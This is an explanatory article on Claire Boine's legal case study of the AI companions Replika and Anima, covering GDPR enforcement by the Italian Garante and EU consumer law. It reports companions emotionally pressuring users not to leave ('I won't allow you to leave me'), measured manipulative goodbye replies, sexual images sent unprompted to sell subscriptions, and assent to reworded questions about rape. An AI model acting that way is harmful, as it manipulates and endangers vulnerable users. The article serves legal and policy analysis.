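# Claire Boine's Case Study on Emotional Attachment to AI Companions and European Law

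## The case study, the apps it tested and the harms it found

An AI companion is a chatbot that is sold as a friend, partner or mentor, keeps a lasting persona and remembers the user. In February 2023, the legal scholar Claire Boine published a case study of two such products, Replika and Anima, in the *MIT Case Studies in Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing*. She examined whether European Union law protects people who become emotionally attached to these chatbots, and concluded that it is only partly equipped to do so.

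Boine is now an assistant professor in technology, law and AI governance at the European University Institute, according to the notes for the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design*. When she worked on the study, she was a doctoral student and belonged to a think tank that was pressing the European Commission over its AI legislation.

Four EU laws are relevant to the case study. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what companies may do with personal data. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) bans misleading and aggressive selling. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for some AI systems and prohibits a few uses. The Product Liability Directive, which the EU revised in 2024 to cover software, makes producers liable for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of fault.

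The study exists in two versions. The 2023 original draws on app tests that Boine began in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. The revision, a chapter of her 2025 dissertation at the University of Ottawa, updates the legal analysis and covers later deaths, lawsuits and research, which provide much of its strongest evidence.

### How Replika and Anima worked

The market for companion apps was small in 2022, with 16 active apps compared with 337 by July 2025, according to counts cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026).

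To set up a Replika, the user gave a name and pronouns and chose interests from a list of about twenty, including career, romance and astrology. The user then picked an avatar, named it, and adjusted its gender, hair, skin, eyes and apparent age. The companion could be a friend, sibling, girlfriend, wife or mentor. Every option except friend required a subscription, as did voice messages and video calls. The app kept a diary written in the companion's voice, and in the first entry the companion described being anxious to meet the user. The app also offered coaching sessions on subjects such as grief and loss, and a help button with links to suicide hotlines. At the end of set-up, the user saw a card warning that the AI "is not equipped to give advice", but Luka Inc., the US company that makes Replika, marketed it as a "mental wellness app".

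Anima worked much the same way. Users adjusted sliders that ran from shy to flirty and from ordinary to mysterious, and answered a question about what they wanted from the relationship, with options including "feel less lonely" and "talk shame-free". They could swap the app's icon, a woman's face, for a bland company logo. Boine entered wine as an interest, and the companion, Cindy, opened by asking about favourite wines. Gifts for Cindy were free or cost about $0.99, and the app gave awards for streaks of messages.

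Replika also sent unrequested messages, including a sexual image within minutes of set-up, and voice recordings that only subscribers could play. The recordings that Boine transcribed are declarations of love, such as "There's a special place in my heart only reserved for you." The words came from a large language model, which generates text based on patterns in a vast body of writing. Replika used OpenAI's GPT-3 until 2021, when Luka switched to its own model, trained partly on Twitter dialogues. It is unclear which model Anima used.

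The design has lasted longer than the models behind it. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues ran a scripted walk-through of the five companion apps with the most users. Replika still had the diary. It also gave daily rewards for logging in, used levels to track the "relationship" and unlock features, and opened with a long survey that covered mental health. The researchers counted 23 places where Replika presented its character as having inner states such as emotions or hunger, more than in any of the other four apps.

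### One tester and a man named John

Boine used both apps as "John", with a female companion set to friendship, because men make up about 75% of users. That figure is rough because it comes from web traffic data and a news item about Xiaoice, a Chinese companion. She bought a subscription only for Replika, to hear the audio messages. She put provocative questions to both chatbots, told Replika three times that John might delete the app, and saved the conversations as screenshots.

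The study's evidence is limited. One person tested two products under one persona, and the study reproduces a handful of exchanges without counting the uneventful ones. Boine also explains that she chose companions because her two earlier studies of EU law had lacked concrete examples of harm, so she was looking for a case where harm was likely. A test like this can show that a product on sale did something at least once, but not how often, and companies have replaced the models since.

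Larger collections of conversations have not established how common these harms are. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 35,390 conversation excerpts, which found six categories of harmful behaviour by companions, including help with self-harm. But those excerpts came from Reddit, as Rauh and colleagues note, and people post the conversations that shocked or delighted them.

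### The claimed benefits

Boine begins with the benefits, though she declines to weigh them against the risks and holds that some documented harms far outweigh any benefit. Ta and colleagues analysed user reviews and found that Replika gave people some company, a place to talk without fear of judgement, and advice when they had nobody else to ask. Ho and colleagues had students disclose personal matters to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person, but a human wrote the replies in both groups. Students who believed they were talking to a chatbot gained as much as the others. The experiment therefore shows that believing the partner is a machine does not reduce the benefit, but it does not test whether a machine's replies are good enough to produce it.

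*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, a longitudinal study from November 2026, reviews newer experiments suggesting that talking to an AI companion can temporarily reduce loneliness, particularly when users feel heard.

The best-known evidence in Replika's favour is a survey that Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford published in 2024. They questioned 1,006 students who used the app. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that 90% were lonely by the survey's measure, far more than in comparable student populations. Thirty of the students said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Luka has cited the research in its marketing.

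In the revision, Boine criticizes this survey at length. She notes that the data are not public, so nobody can check the findings. Maples and colleagues wrote that Replika was not focused on therapy at the time, but Boine cites company slides from 2019 that presented it as a friend for people "suffering with mental health problems". Drawing on a complaint by three nonprofits to the US Federal Trade Commission, she adds that students are not representative of the customers Luka advertises to and that the 2021 model is no longer in use. Her strongest objection is that the thirty were also more likely than other respondents to seek guidance from academic counsellors, so Replika may have taken the place of a professional who would have noticed the danger.

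That is possible, but it is a conjecture. The survey offers some evidence against it, since respondents more often reported that Replika stimulated their human relationships than that it displaced them. A clearer weakness is that the survey had no comparison group, and the figure of thirty depends on people's own judgement of what they would otherwise have done. Still, if even a few of them are right, the benefit is very large, and Boine does not have the numbers to show that the harms far outweigh it.

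### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence is attachment so strong that the user continues the relationship even though it harms them. Boine could not show this through her own conversations, because John was not attached to anyone. She relies instead on Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, who analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users and drew their categories from the posts rather than testing a hypothesis set in advance.

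Some users had come to put the chatbot's needs above their own. Laestadius and colleagues traced this partly to the chatbot itself, which demanded attention and expressed needs and feelings that users then felt obliged to look after. When a software update changed a companion's behaviour, users who were attached to it suffered. One described crying to sleep after losing "the one friend who would not leave them", and others felt suicidal. The posts make it believable that attachment can cause such harm, but they are weak evidence of how many users are affected, since people who write about distress on a forum are not a representative sample of everyone who downloads the app.

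Relief and dependence can occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational harm, dependence often meant returning to the companion repeatedly for reassurance, and one participant was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Hadero (2024), however, interviewed a user of the app Paradot who noticed how much time the companion was taking and cut back to about once a week.

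Controlled trials have so far been less alarming than the forum posts. Guingrich and Graziano registered their analysis plan in advance and randomly assigned 183 people either to chat daily with a companion or to play word games for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

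A larger experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages, and measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. It was part of a wider project by MIT and OpenAI. According to the Bennett School at Cambridge (2025), the project found that heavier daily use was correlated with more loneliness and less social contact, though this may be because lonely people chat more.

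The trials offer limited reassurance, because chatting for three or four weeks at a researcher's request is very different from seeking out a "wife" and keeping her for two years. The null result is evidence against the idea that companions harm the typical new user, or that the format is addictive in itself. But a trial of 183 volunteers could easily miss people like those whose accounts Laestadius and colleagues read, who are probably a minority. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a paradox that would fit both sets of findings, in which people turn to a companion because they are lonely and get some relief, but continued use can then deepen their disconnection from people offline.

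### Harmful replies

In her own tests, Boine asked both apps about sexual violence, first directly and then in other words. When she asked whether John should commit a rape, Replika called it a horrible crime. When she asked whether the act would be exciting, Replika approved, whether or not the question used the word "rape". Anima's reply to the direct question was incoherent and read like assent, but the app mostly rejected the reworded versions.

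When John mentioned suicide, Replika checked what he meant and then gave him a link to a hotline, while Anima only said it was sorry. Both apps agreed with an insult to women in general.

The obvious explanation is that Luka had prepared safe answers to certain phrasings, and a small change of wording bypassed them. But Boine prints only one reply per question, and these models can answer the same question differently at different times, so some of the reversal may be chance. Either way, a companion that condemns a crime in one sentence and encourages it in the next is unsafe for a user in a bad state of mind.

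### Damage to human relationships

AI companions harm users directly when they give bad advice. John told Replika that he might delete the app because his wife disliked its romantic messages, and Replika replied that it was surprising she valued monogamy.

Boine's larger worry is an indirect harm to users' relationships with other people. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder and chief executive, has described the product as always there and never critical. Boine argues that people who get used to this may lose the ability to handle frustration, or never develop it, and so find it harder to live with real people, who disagree and are sometimes busy. She supports this with work that did not study companion users: the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno's suggestion that heavy contact with robots could erode the capacity to accept otherness, and research that links overpraise of children with narcissism.

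*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has since provided better evidence. It reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced interaction with other people, which is close to the path Boine proposed. Together with the null result of the 21-day trial, this suggests that duration is the deciding factor, though a prediction over time is weaker evidence of causation than random assignment.

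### Sexism and racism

Boine also argues that companions reinforce prejudice. Depounti and colleagues studied Reddit discussions by men who "trained" their Replika girlfriends, and found that they wanted a partner who was submissive but had a sassy mind of her own. Other users insulted their female chatbots and boasted about it online. Some reported racist remarks from Replikas they had given a Black appearance, and one complained that a dark-skinned companion kept saying she was blushing, as if white were the default.

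The examples are real, but the study gives no evidence that users go on to behave this way with other people. The apps also differ. In 2025, Rauh and colleagues recorded 55 instances of stereotyping or erotica across their five apps, with 33 in Linky and only 2 in Replika. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others.

### The update of February 2023

Replika's terms of service allowed Luka to change or end the service "with or without notice", while Anima promised 30 days' warning. Boine had read Replika's clause and wondered what would happen to dependent users if Luka ever used it. She found out when Luka did so in the month her case study was published.

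In early February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now asked to change the subject. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* reports that Luka gave no warning and that users learned the change was deliberate only a week later, through the administrator of a Facebook group. In Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), a Reuters story, a man who had "married" his Replika in the app described her as "a shell of her former self." PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reports that others called the relationships mental health lifelines. Luka replied that it had never intended the app for erotic role-play, and users responded with screenshots of its advertisements.

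In late March, Kuyda restored the old version for customers who had signed up before 1 February, as the Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports.

The update gave researchers a natural experiment because it changed many users' companions at once. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) estimates that roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and treats their distress as a reaction to a break in identity, in which users felt that the partner they knew had gone. Pasandi and Pasandi describe this Harvard Business School research as causal evidence that the change worsened users' mental health. This research is the best support for Boine's account of dependence because the harm followed a change the company made, and did not just reflect the characteristics of people who use such apps.

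Many people blamed the removal on the Garante, the Italian data protection authority. At the start of that month it had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risk to children and emotionally vulnerable people. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* presents the removal as a response to the order, and the complaints began within days of it. Kuyda gave a different reason in The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, saying that with more powerful models, Luka could not make unfiltered conversation safe for everyone. An order about Italian users' data also does not explain why adults in America lost a feature they had paid for. The order may well have sped up the removal, but the claim that it was the cause is unproven.

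The same kind of loss has occurred elsewhere. Figueroa (2026) describes the distress of a group of women after a popular "boyfriend app" abruptly closed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) includes exposure to product shutdown as one of the four traits it analyses in detail, but presents the link to harm as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The revision added the most serious cases. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested a man at Windsor Castle who had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it later emerged that his Replika had encouraged him. In March 2023, the press reported the suicide of a Belgian man after long conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai, which had gone along with his idea of sacrificing himself for the climate. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had fallen in love with a companion on the platform Character.AI, took his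 own life in 2024 (Boine's text at one point misprints the year as 2014), and his mother sued that October. In December 2024, another family sued in Texas, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had told their autistic son that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Florida case, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death. The Bennett School describes the psychological mechanisms behind such tragedies as unclear.

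## Data protection law and the Italian action against Replika

If a man in Milan tells his Replika that he no longer sleeps with his wife and sometimes wishes he were dead, the GDPR applies to that message. The law covers any information about an identifiable person, and Luka can link the message to an account with the man's name, email address and date of birth. Luka is based in San Francisco, but the GDPR binds any company that offers services to people in the EU.

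### What Luka does with a message

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, its final decision on Replika, summarises a letter from Luka explaining how the company uses messages. The model generates each reply from the latest messages, and Luka stores conversations on encrypted databases in the United States so that the chat can continue smoothly. Luka also uses snippets of conversations and the reactions that users click, such as "love" or "offensive", to improve the model. It told the Garante that it first removes names, phone numbers and other identifiers, and then shuffles the snippets.

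The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. Luka relies on its contract with the user to process conversations, since the companion cannot answer a message without processing it. Luka claims a "legitimate interest" in using data to improve the model. This basis has a three-step test: the company's interest must be lawful, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and users' interests must not outweigh it.

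Luka also maintains that it uses no personal data to develop the model, because it has removed the identifiers. But removing identifiers is itself a use of personal data, and a snippet about a scandal in a small town can identify someone without naming them.

The man's message is also about sex and mental health, which Article 9 of the GDPR treats as sensitive. Companies may process such data only under a short list of exceptions, which includes explicit consent but not a contract. Luka answered that it does not collect sensitive data, because users share it spontaneously and so give explicit consent.

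This argument is weak because a user who types a secret into a chat has not thereby agreed to what the company will do with it, and the disclosure is often not entirely spontaneous. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes companions as personas that "proactively ask users personal questions". Boine, citing the legal scholar Ryan Calo, warns of "disclosure ratcheting", in which a chatbot appears to confide something intimate so that the user will do the same.

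### What the user can demand

The man can ask Luka what data it holds about him, get a copy, and have it corrected or deleted. He can also object to uses of his data that the service does not need, so he could try to keep his words out of model training. He cannot keep talking to Replika while objecting to the data processing that the conversation requires.

In the revision, Boine finds that most of the GDPR's principles do little for users of AI companions. Data minimisation allows a company to collect only the data its purpose requires, and purpose limitation restricts the use of that data to the same purpose. But Replika's stated purpose is personalised conversation from which the companion can learn, so almost anything a user confides serves that purpose.

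Boine is right about the use of data for the conversation itself, but purpose limitation still matters when the data is used for training, which is a different use. Data minimisation also proved more useful in Italy than she expected. The Garante reasoned that if Replika was only for adults, Luka did not need any data from children, so it had collected too much by letting them use the app.

Boine objects to relying on consent because almost nobody reads privacy policies. She draws on Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who distinguish between people who do not understand what they are agreeing to, people who would suffer a serious loss by refusing, and people, such as children, who cannot legally consent. An adult in love with an AI companion may well suffer a serious loss by refusing.

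Luka relies on its contract with users, rather than their consent, to process ordinary conversations, so a better consent form would change little for them. The contract gives users less control than consent would, because they cannot end the contract and keep the companion. Boine's criticism matters most for sensitive data, where Luka does claim to have consent.

Boine points out that exercising the right to erasure also means losing access to the service, so a dependent user would have to give up the companion to get a confession deleted. If the company has passed the data on, the user would then have to track down the copies, possibly at hundreds of data brokers.

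How likely that is depends on the app. According to Boine's reading of the privacy policies, Replika does not sell the content of conversations, but it shares the advertising IDs and IP addresses of visitors to its website. Anima's policy is less clear and seems to allow it to share conversations with third parties. Character.AI collects location and usage data, and discloses information to advertising and analytics companies, among others. The companies may not do everything their policies allow.

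The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by automated systems, but Boine cites Bart van der Sloot's view that the rule is worded so narrowly that it has almost no practical role. Luka says that Replika makes no decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on users, and the Garante accepted this.

### The impact assessment

Boine thinks the impact assessment may be the part of the GDPR most relevant to AI companions. Before a company begins any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, it must write an assessment of the risks and the measures it will take against them. These risks include more than data leaks. Unlike the other protections, the assessment does not depend on a lonely user reading a policy or refusing an offer.

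In October 2017, the EU's data protection regulators published nine criteria for deciding when a company needs an assessment. Meeting two is normally enough. Boine argues that companions meet at least three:

- They process sensitive or highly personal data, since most conversations concern private life and the exposure of a sexual exchange could do serious damage.
- Their users are often vulnerable. Replika advertises to lonely people and those with mental health problems, and emotional dependence gives the company power over them.
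- They use new technology. Chatbots capable of open-ended, humanlike conversation were not available to the public when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016.

Large-scale processing is another of the nine, and an app with millions of users surely meets it too.

The guidelines illustrate high risk with hospital records, workplace monitoring and a national credit database. Boine objects that the regulators were thinking of settings that already looked serious, and that data from apparently trivial settings can also put people at risk. Her criticism of the examples is fair, but the criteria easily cover AI companions.

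Boine's more important objection is that an impact assessment is still self-regulation, because the company judges its own product and nobody else might check the result unless a regulator investigates. The GDPR requires a company to consult the regulator before processing the data if its assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, but the company decides whether there is such a risk.

Boine found no public trace of an impact assessment by Character.AI, Anima or Chai, and concludes that most companies have not done one. This is weak evidence, because the GDPR does not require companies to publish their assessments. But she was at least partly right about Character.AI. In July 2026, the Garante fined its owner €158,000 for several violations, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that one of them was preparing the impact assessment late.

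Luka had an assessment, but the copy it sent to the Garante had no date or signature, so it could not show that Luka had worked out its legal bases before the regulator intervened. In the assessment, Luka also claimed a legitimate interest in developing the model without applying the three-step test.

Boine writes that the Garante found Luka's impact assessment insufficient and asked the company to revise it. The published decision contains the criticism but no order to revise, and Luka had itself promised a review in March 2023. The Garante also did not find a breach of the article that requires impact assessments. If anything, this strengthens Boine's objection, since the regulator read a deficient assessment and its published orders do not address it.

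### The Italian case

In January 2023, Chiara Tadini wrote two articles about Replika for the Italian news site Today, one under a headline saying that the app asked minors for sexy photos. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative after the press reported on tests of the app.

On 2 February 2023, the Garante's president signed an urgent order, the *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, which Boine's revision misdates to March. The Garante had found that Replika asked for only a name, an email address and a gender at registration, and took no action if a user then explicitly said they were a child. The app stores rated Replika as suitable for people over 17, while its terms of service barred children under 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18.

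The Garante also held that Luka could not rely on a contract to process children's data, because children in Italy cannot legally enter into such a contract. It cited breaches of five articles, including Article 9 on sensitive data, and ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the data of everyone in Italy. Ignoring the order would have been a criminal offence.

Luka blocked Replika in Italy and began asking the Garante to lift the restriction. By the end of March, Luka reported that it had put an age gate on every registration page, updated its privacy policy and limited sexual conversation to existing users. In June it offered to remove sexual conversation for Italian users and to sell them a "romantic" version, arguing that the payment card would serve as an extra age check.

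On 22 June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend the restriction on six conditions. By 28 July, Luka had to provide:

- an updated privacy policy, shown to users before they registered
- an age gate on all registration pages
- a "cooling-off period" to stop children who had been refused from trying again with a different date of birth
- a simple way for users to exercise their data rights

Luka also had to submit two plans at least 15 days before reopening in Italy, one for keeping out under-18s and one for letting users flag inappropriate replies. It declared in July that it had met all six conditions.

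In February 2024 the Garante notified Luka of formal charges. Luka did not reply or ask for a hearing. It had earlier claimed to have an office in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch regulator the lead authority, but it gave no company name, address or documents to prove it. The Garante rejected the claim and decided the case itself.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, lists the action against Replika as a national case in its summary *AI*. Its national status made the case simpler but limited its reach, because the Garante could act only for people in Italy. A regulator in France or Spain that wanted the same protection would have to take its own action.

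### The decision of April 2025

On 10 April 2025, the Garante found that Luka had broken the GDPR in three main ways, judging the service as it stood on 2 February 2023:

| Failure | Articles breached |
|---|---|
| Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of data, including model training | 5(1)(a) and 6 |
| The privacy policy was incomplete, misleading and available only in English | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 |
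| Luka had no age checks, so it processed children's data for a service meant for adults | 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1) |

The Garante announced a fine of €5 million in its press notice *AI* on 19 May.

The Garante did not uphold a separate charge about children's consent. It reasoned that Replika "was not, and is not, offered to minors", so Luka did not need a legal basis for processing their data. This is hard to reconcile with its 2023 order, in which it noted that the terms of service admitted teenagers with a parent's permission. The reasoning also benefits companies that declare a service adults-only, though Luka was still fined for failing to enforce the age limit.

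By the time of the decision, Luka had corrected its explanation of the legal bases. Its privacy policy was still only in English, gave no storage periods and could mislead users about transfers of data to the United States. The age checks also had serious flaws:

- After signing up with a false date of birth, a child could enter the real one in the profile and keep using the app.
- The cooling-off period was supposed to last 24 hours, but a child could get around it by opening a private browser window and entering a new email address, even a made-up one.
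- Replika reacted only to an unmistakable statement that the user was under 18, and even then it simply asked the user to confirm that they were an adult.

The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the policy and the age checks, and 60 days to report on what it had done. Users could now flag inappropriate replies, but the Garante could not tell what effect this had.

Luka challenged the decision in court. According to the Garante's notice, the appeal is pending and the Garante is not applying the extra penalty of publishing the injunction order in the meantime. The published decision omits the passages on the fine.

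The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model. It asked what kinds of personal data Luka uses, how it assesses the risks, and whether it makes the data anonymous or replaces identifying details. This inquiry could decide whether Luka may use snippets of the Milan man's confession for training, which the April decision expressly left open. The Garante's pages on the case give no outcome for either the appeal or the inquiry.

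The Character.AI case of 2026 followed a similar pattern, although that service admits minors. The Garante fined the company about 3% of what it had fined Luka. According to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*, it also ordered better age checks, a working cooling-off period, and private settings by default for minors' accounts. The company has 120 days to report back.

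### Are the harms of companions data harms?

Boine concludes that most harms caused by AI companions do not concern personal data, and that data protection law cannot solve them as such. The outcome for adults in Italy supports her conclusion. In 2023 the Garante noted that an app designed to influence users' mood could increase the risk to vulnerable people. Two years later, it ordered little more for adults than a better privacy policy. Boine notes that the Garante had no power over Replika's therapeutic marketing.

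The Garante's strongest measure was also a poor fit for users who were attached to their companions. To protect children, the regulator ordered Luka to stop processing the data of all users in Italy, so adults lost access to their companions too. Boine includes the sudden loss of a companion among the harms the law should prevent.

The Garante did more to protect children than Boine's conclusion suggests. Luka said its mobile app already had an age gate, but the Garante found that there had been no age checks at all before it intervened. Within two months of the intervention, Luka had blocked the service in Italy and introduced new checks. The main danger to children was sexual content and unsuitable replies, not leaked data, but the Garante could still act on it through rules on data minimisation and the design of data processing. Boine calls the measures a step in the right direction, which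 seems fair given how easily a child could still gain access.

Many legal scholars have proposed using data protection law against the harms of AI. Boine suggests this is because many of them worked on privacy before AI, but that explains their interest without showing that they are wrong. Her better argument draws on Tom Dobber, Ronan Ó Fathaigh and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who found that the GDPR's general rules suit political micro-targeting poorly because so much depends on context. The rules suit AI companions poorly for the same reason. An affectionate message may comfort one user and deepen another's dependence, and a regulator cannot tell which from a privacy policy.

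Still, the Italian case left two of the most promising parts of the GDPR largely untested. The Garante cited the rules on sensitive data (Article 9) in 2023 but left them out of the later charges, so it never ruled on Luka's claim that users consent by volunteering sensitive information. If a regulator rejected that claim, Luka would probably have to ask clearly for users' consent before processing what they said about sex or health, and let them withdraw it. This would help new users understand what they were agreeing to, but someone already in love with a companion would probably agree anyway.

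Boine treats the duty of fairness mainly as a duty to inform users, but it could cover more than that. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on data protection by design, companies should also not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. The Garante quotes these guidelines in its decision, though not on this point. If a company used the Milan man's confession to choose when to sell him a subscription, it would be using his personal data to exploit his loneliness. Luka told the Garante that it does not use conversations for advertising or marketing.

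Boine's conclusion therefore holds for some harms but is too strong for others. A chatbot could encourage a crime in reply to a stranger's first question without having stored anything about that person, and privacy law can do little about that. But when a companion records that a user fears being abandoned, and the company uses that fear to keep him subscribed, the use of his data is part of the harm.

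## Consumer law, manipulative design and vulnerable users

Replika's therapeutic marketing was outside the Garante's powers, but it falls under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005. Boine considers the directive the most useful EU law for users of AI companions, if national authorities enforce it.

### What makes a practice unfair

A company can break the directive in four ways:

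- It does something on a list of practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness.
- It misleads the average consumer, for example about a product's benefits or risks, or leaves out information that the consumer needs.
- It acts aggressively, using harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on someone, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.
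- It falls short of professional diligence, the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest trader, and this materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to.

If a misleading or aggressive practice is not on the list, an authority has to show that it is likely to cause consumers to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. These decisions include buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product, or using a contractual right such as cancellation.

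Subscribing to Replika is clearly a transactional decision, but staying in a chat for another ten minutes may not be. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that the term also covers decisions directly linked to a purchase, such as entering a shop. The European Commission's 2021 guidance also includes continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. Courts do not have to follow the guidance, but this broader reading makes sense for an app that earns money from adverts, because the time users spend on it generates revenue.

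### The blurred selfie

After only 16 messages, Replika told John that it missed him and offered to send a selfie. The picture was sexual, although he had chosen a friend rather than a girlfriend, and it was blurred until he subscribed. Boine later learned that Replika usually asks whether users want a regular or a "spicy" selfie, but it had not asked John. She suspects that the aim was to arouse users by surprise so that they would pay.

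The app was asking John to buy something, which clearly involved a transactional decision. Luka also cannot easily blame an unpredictable model, because the blurring and the payment prompt are product features. The three nonprofits that complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later described the same sales tactic. According to Chow (2025), in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, they also alleged that Replika promoted its premium version at emotionally or sexually charged moments.

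It is less clear that the picture would sway the average consumer, who can ignore it. One image is probably not harassment, and 16 messages are hardly enough to give a chatbot power over a user. The better argument is that Replika misled John by offering a selfie as a friend without saying it was sexual. An authority could also argue that a careful company would not send sexual images to someone who had chosen friendship. The case would be much stronger if the user were a child.

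### The refusal to let John go

John raised the idea of deleting the app in three conversations, and Boine describes the replies as threats and emotional blackmail. In the conversation she prints in full, Replika replied, "I won't allow you to leave me." When John explained that talking to it was hurting him, it apologised but refused again. It still refused after he said he would stop eating until it let him go.

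Deleting an app is a decision to dispose of a product, and Replika was clearly pressing John not to do it. It is doubtful that this pressure would significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, because Replika could not stop John from deleting the app, which would have taken him seconds. John also kept asking for permission to leave, which prompts a chatbot playing a partner to say no.

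A dependent user might find the same words much harder to ignore. Laestadius and colleagues found that some users felt obliged to look after their companion's needs, and a plea not to leave exploits that feeling. This is close to undue influence, because the attachment gives the company power over the user. Authorities judging whether a practice is aggressive also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. John had told Replika that it was hurting him, but it is uncertain whether Luka "knows" something just because a user typed it into the chat.

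Luka could also argue that the refusal was not its own practice, since the model generated the words. This defence looks weak because the directive covers any conduct or communication by a trader that is directly connected with selling or supplying a product, and it does not require intent. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave the wrong date to a customer who was trying to time his cancellation. The Court of Justice held that this could be an unfair practice even though it was a mistake and affected only one person. A company that uses a chatbot to talk to its customers should not get more lenient treatment than one that uses employees. Luka would have a better defence if the user had deliberately created a jealous character, because the user would then have asked for the possessive reply.

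### How companions respond to goodbyes

Boine's three conversations cannot show how often companions behave like this. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

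The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The Replika conversations all used new profiles, so its manipulative replies did not depend on a long relationship.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, each participant chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

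| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the app test | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell the user | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
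| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Neutral goodbye | n/a | 0.23 | 16 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to write back after each of the five manipulative replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

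These results help to meet the average consumer test, because the participants were ordinary adults with no attachment to the chatbot. But the longest average delay was under two minutes, and the experiments did not measure whether anyone bought or cancelled anything. The legal argument therefore depends on treating continued use as a transactional decision. That is easier to argue about PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, which showed adverts at the time, than about Replika.

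Flourish's result shows that a company can build a companion that doesn't pressure users to stay, which is relevant to professional diligence. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the other companies wrote these tactics into their prompts or whether they emerged from training. This matters little under the UCPD, because a company can break the rules without meaning to.

Regulators cannot rely on users to report the problem. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated the company. The forbidding and needy replies made them more inclined to quit the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" message, which kept people chatting longest, had neither effect.

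### Therapeutic marketing

Advertising is probably the easiest practice for an authority to challenge, because the authority can compare a company's promises with the evidence. Anima's page in the Google Play store offered "a friendly AI therapist in your pocket". The US complaint includes Facebook adverts for Replika aimed at people who felt anxious, lonely or hurt after a break-up, and one that described generational trauma and offered to heal the reader's soul. Other adverts claimed that Replika could triple a user's income, teach languages or meet emotional needs better than a human partner.

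Under the UCPD, an authority or court can require a company to prove its factual claims. Advertisers may make exaggerated claims that nobody takes literally, such as that a chatbot is "always on your side", but users could take a promise to get rid of anxiety literally. A false claim to cure depression would be on the list of practices that are always unfair. The warning at the end of Replika's set-up does not correct a misleading advert, because users see it only after the advert has persuaded them to download the app.

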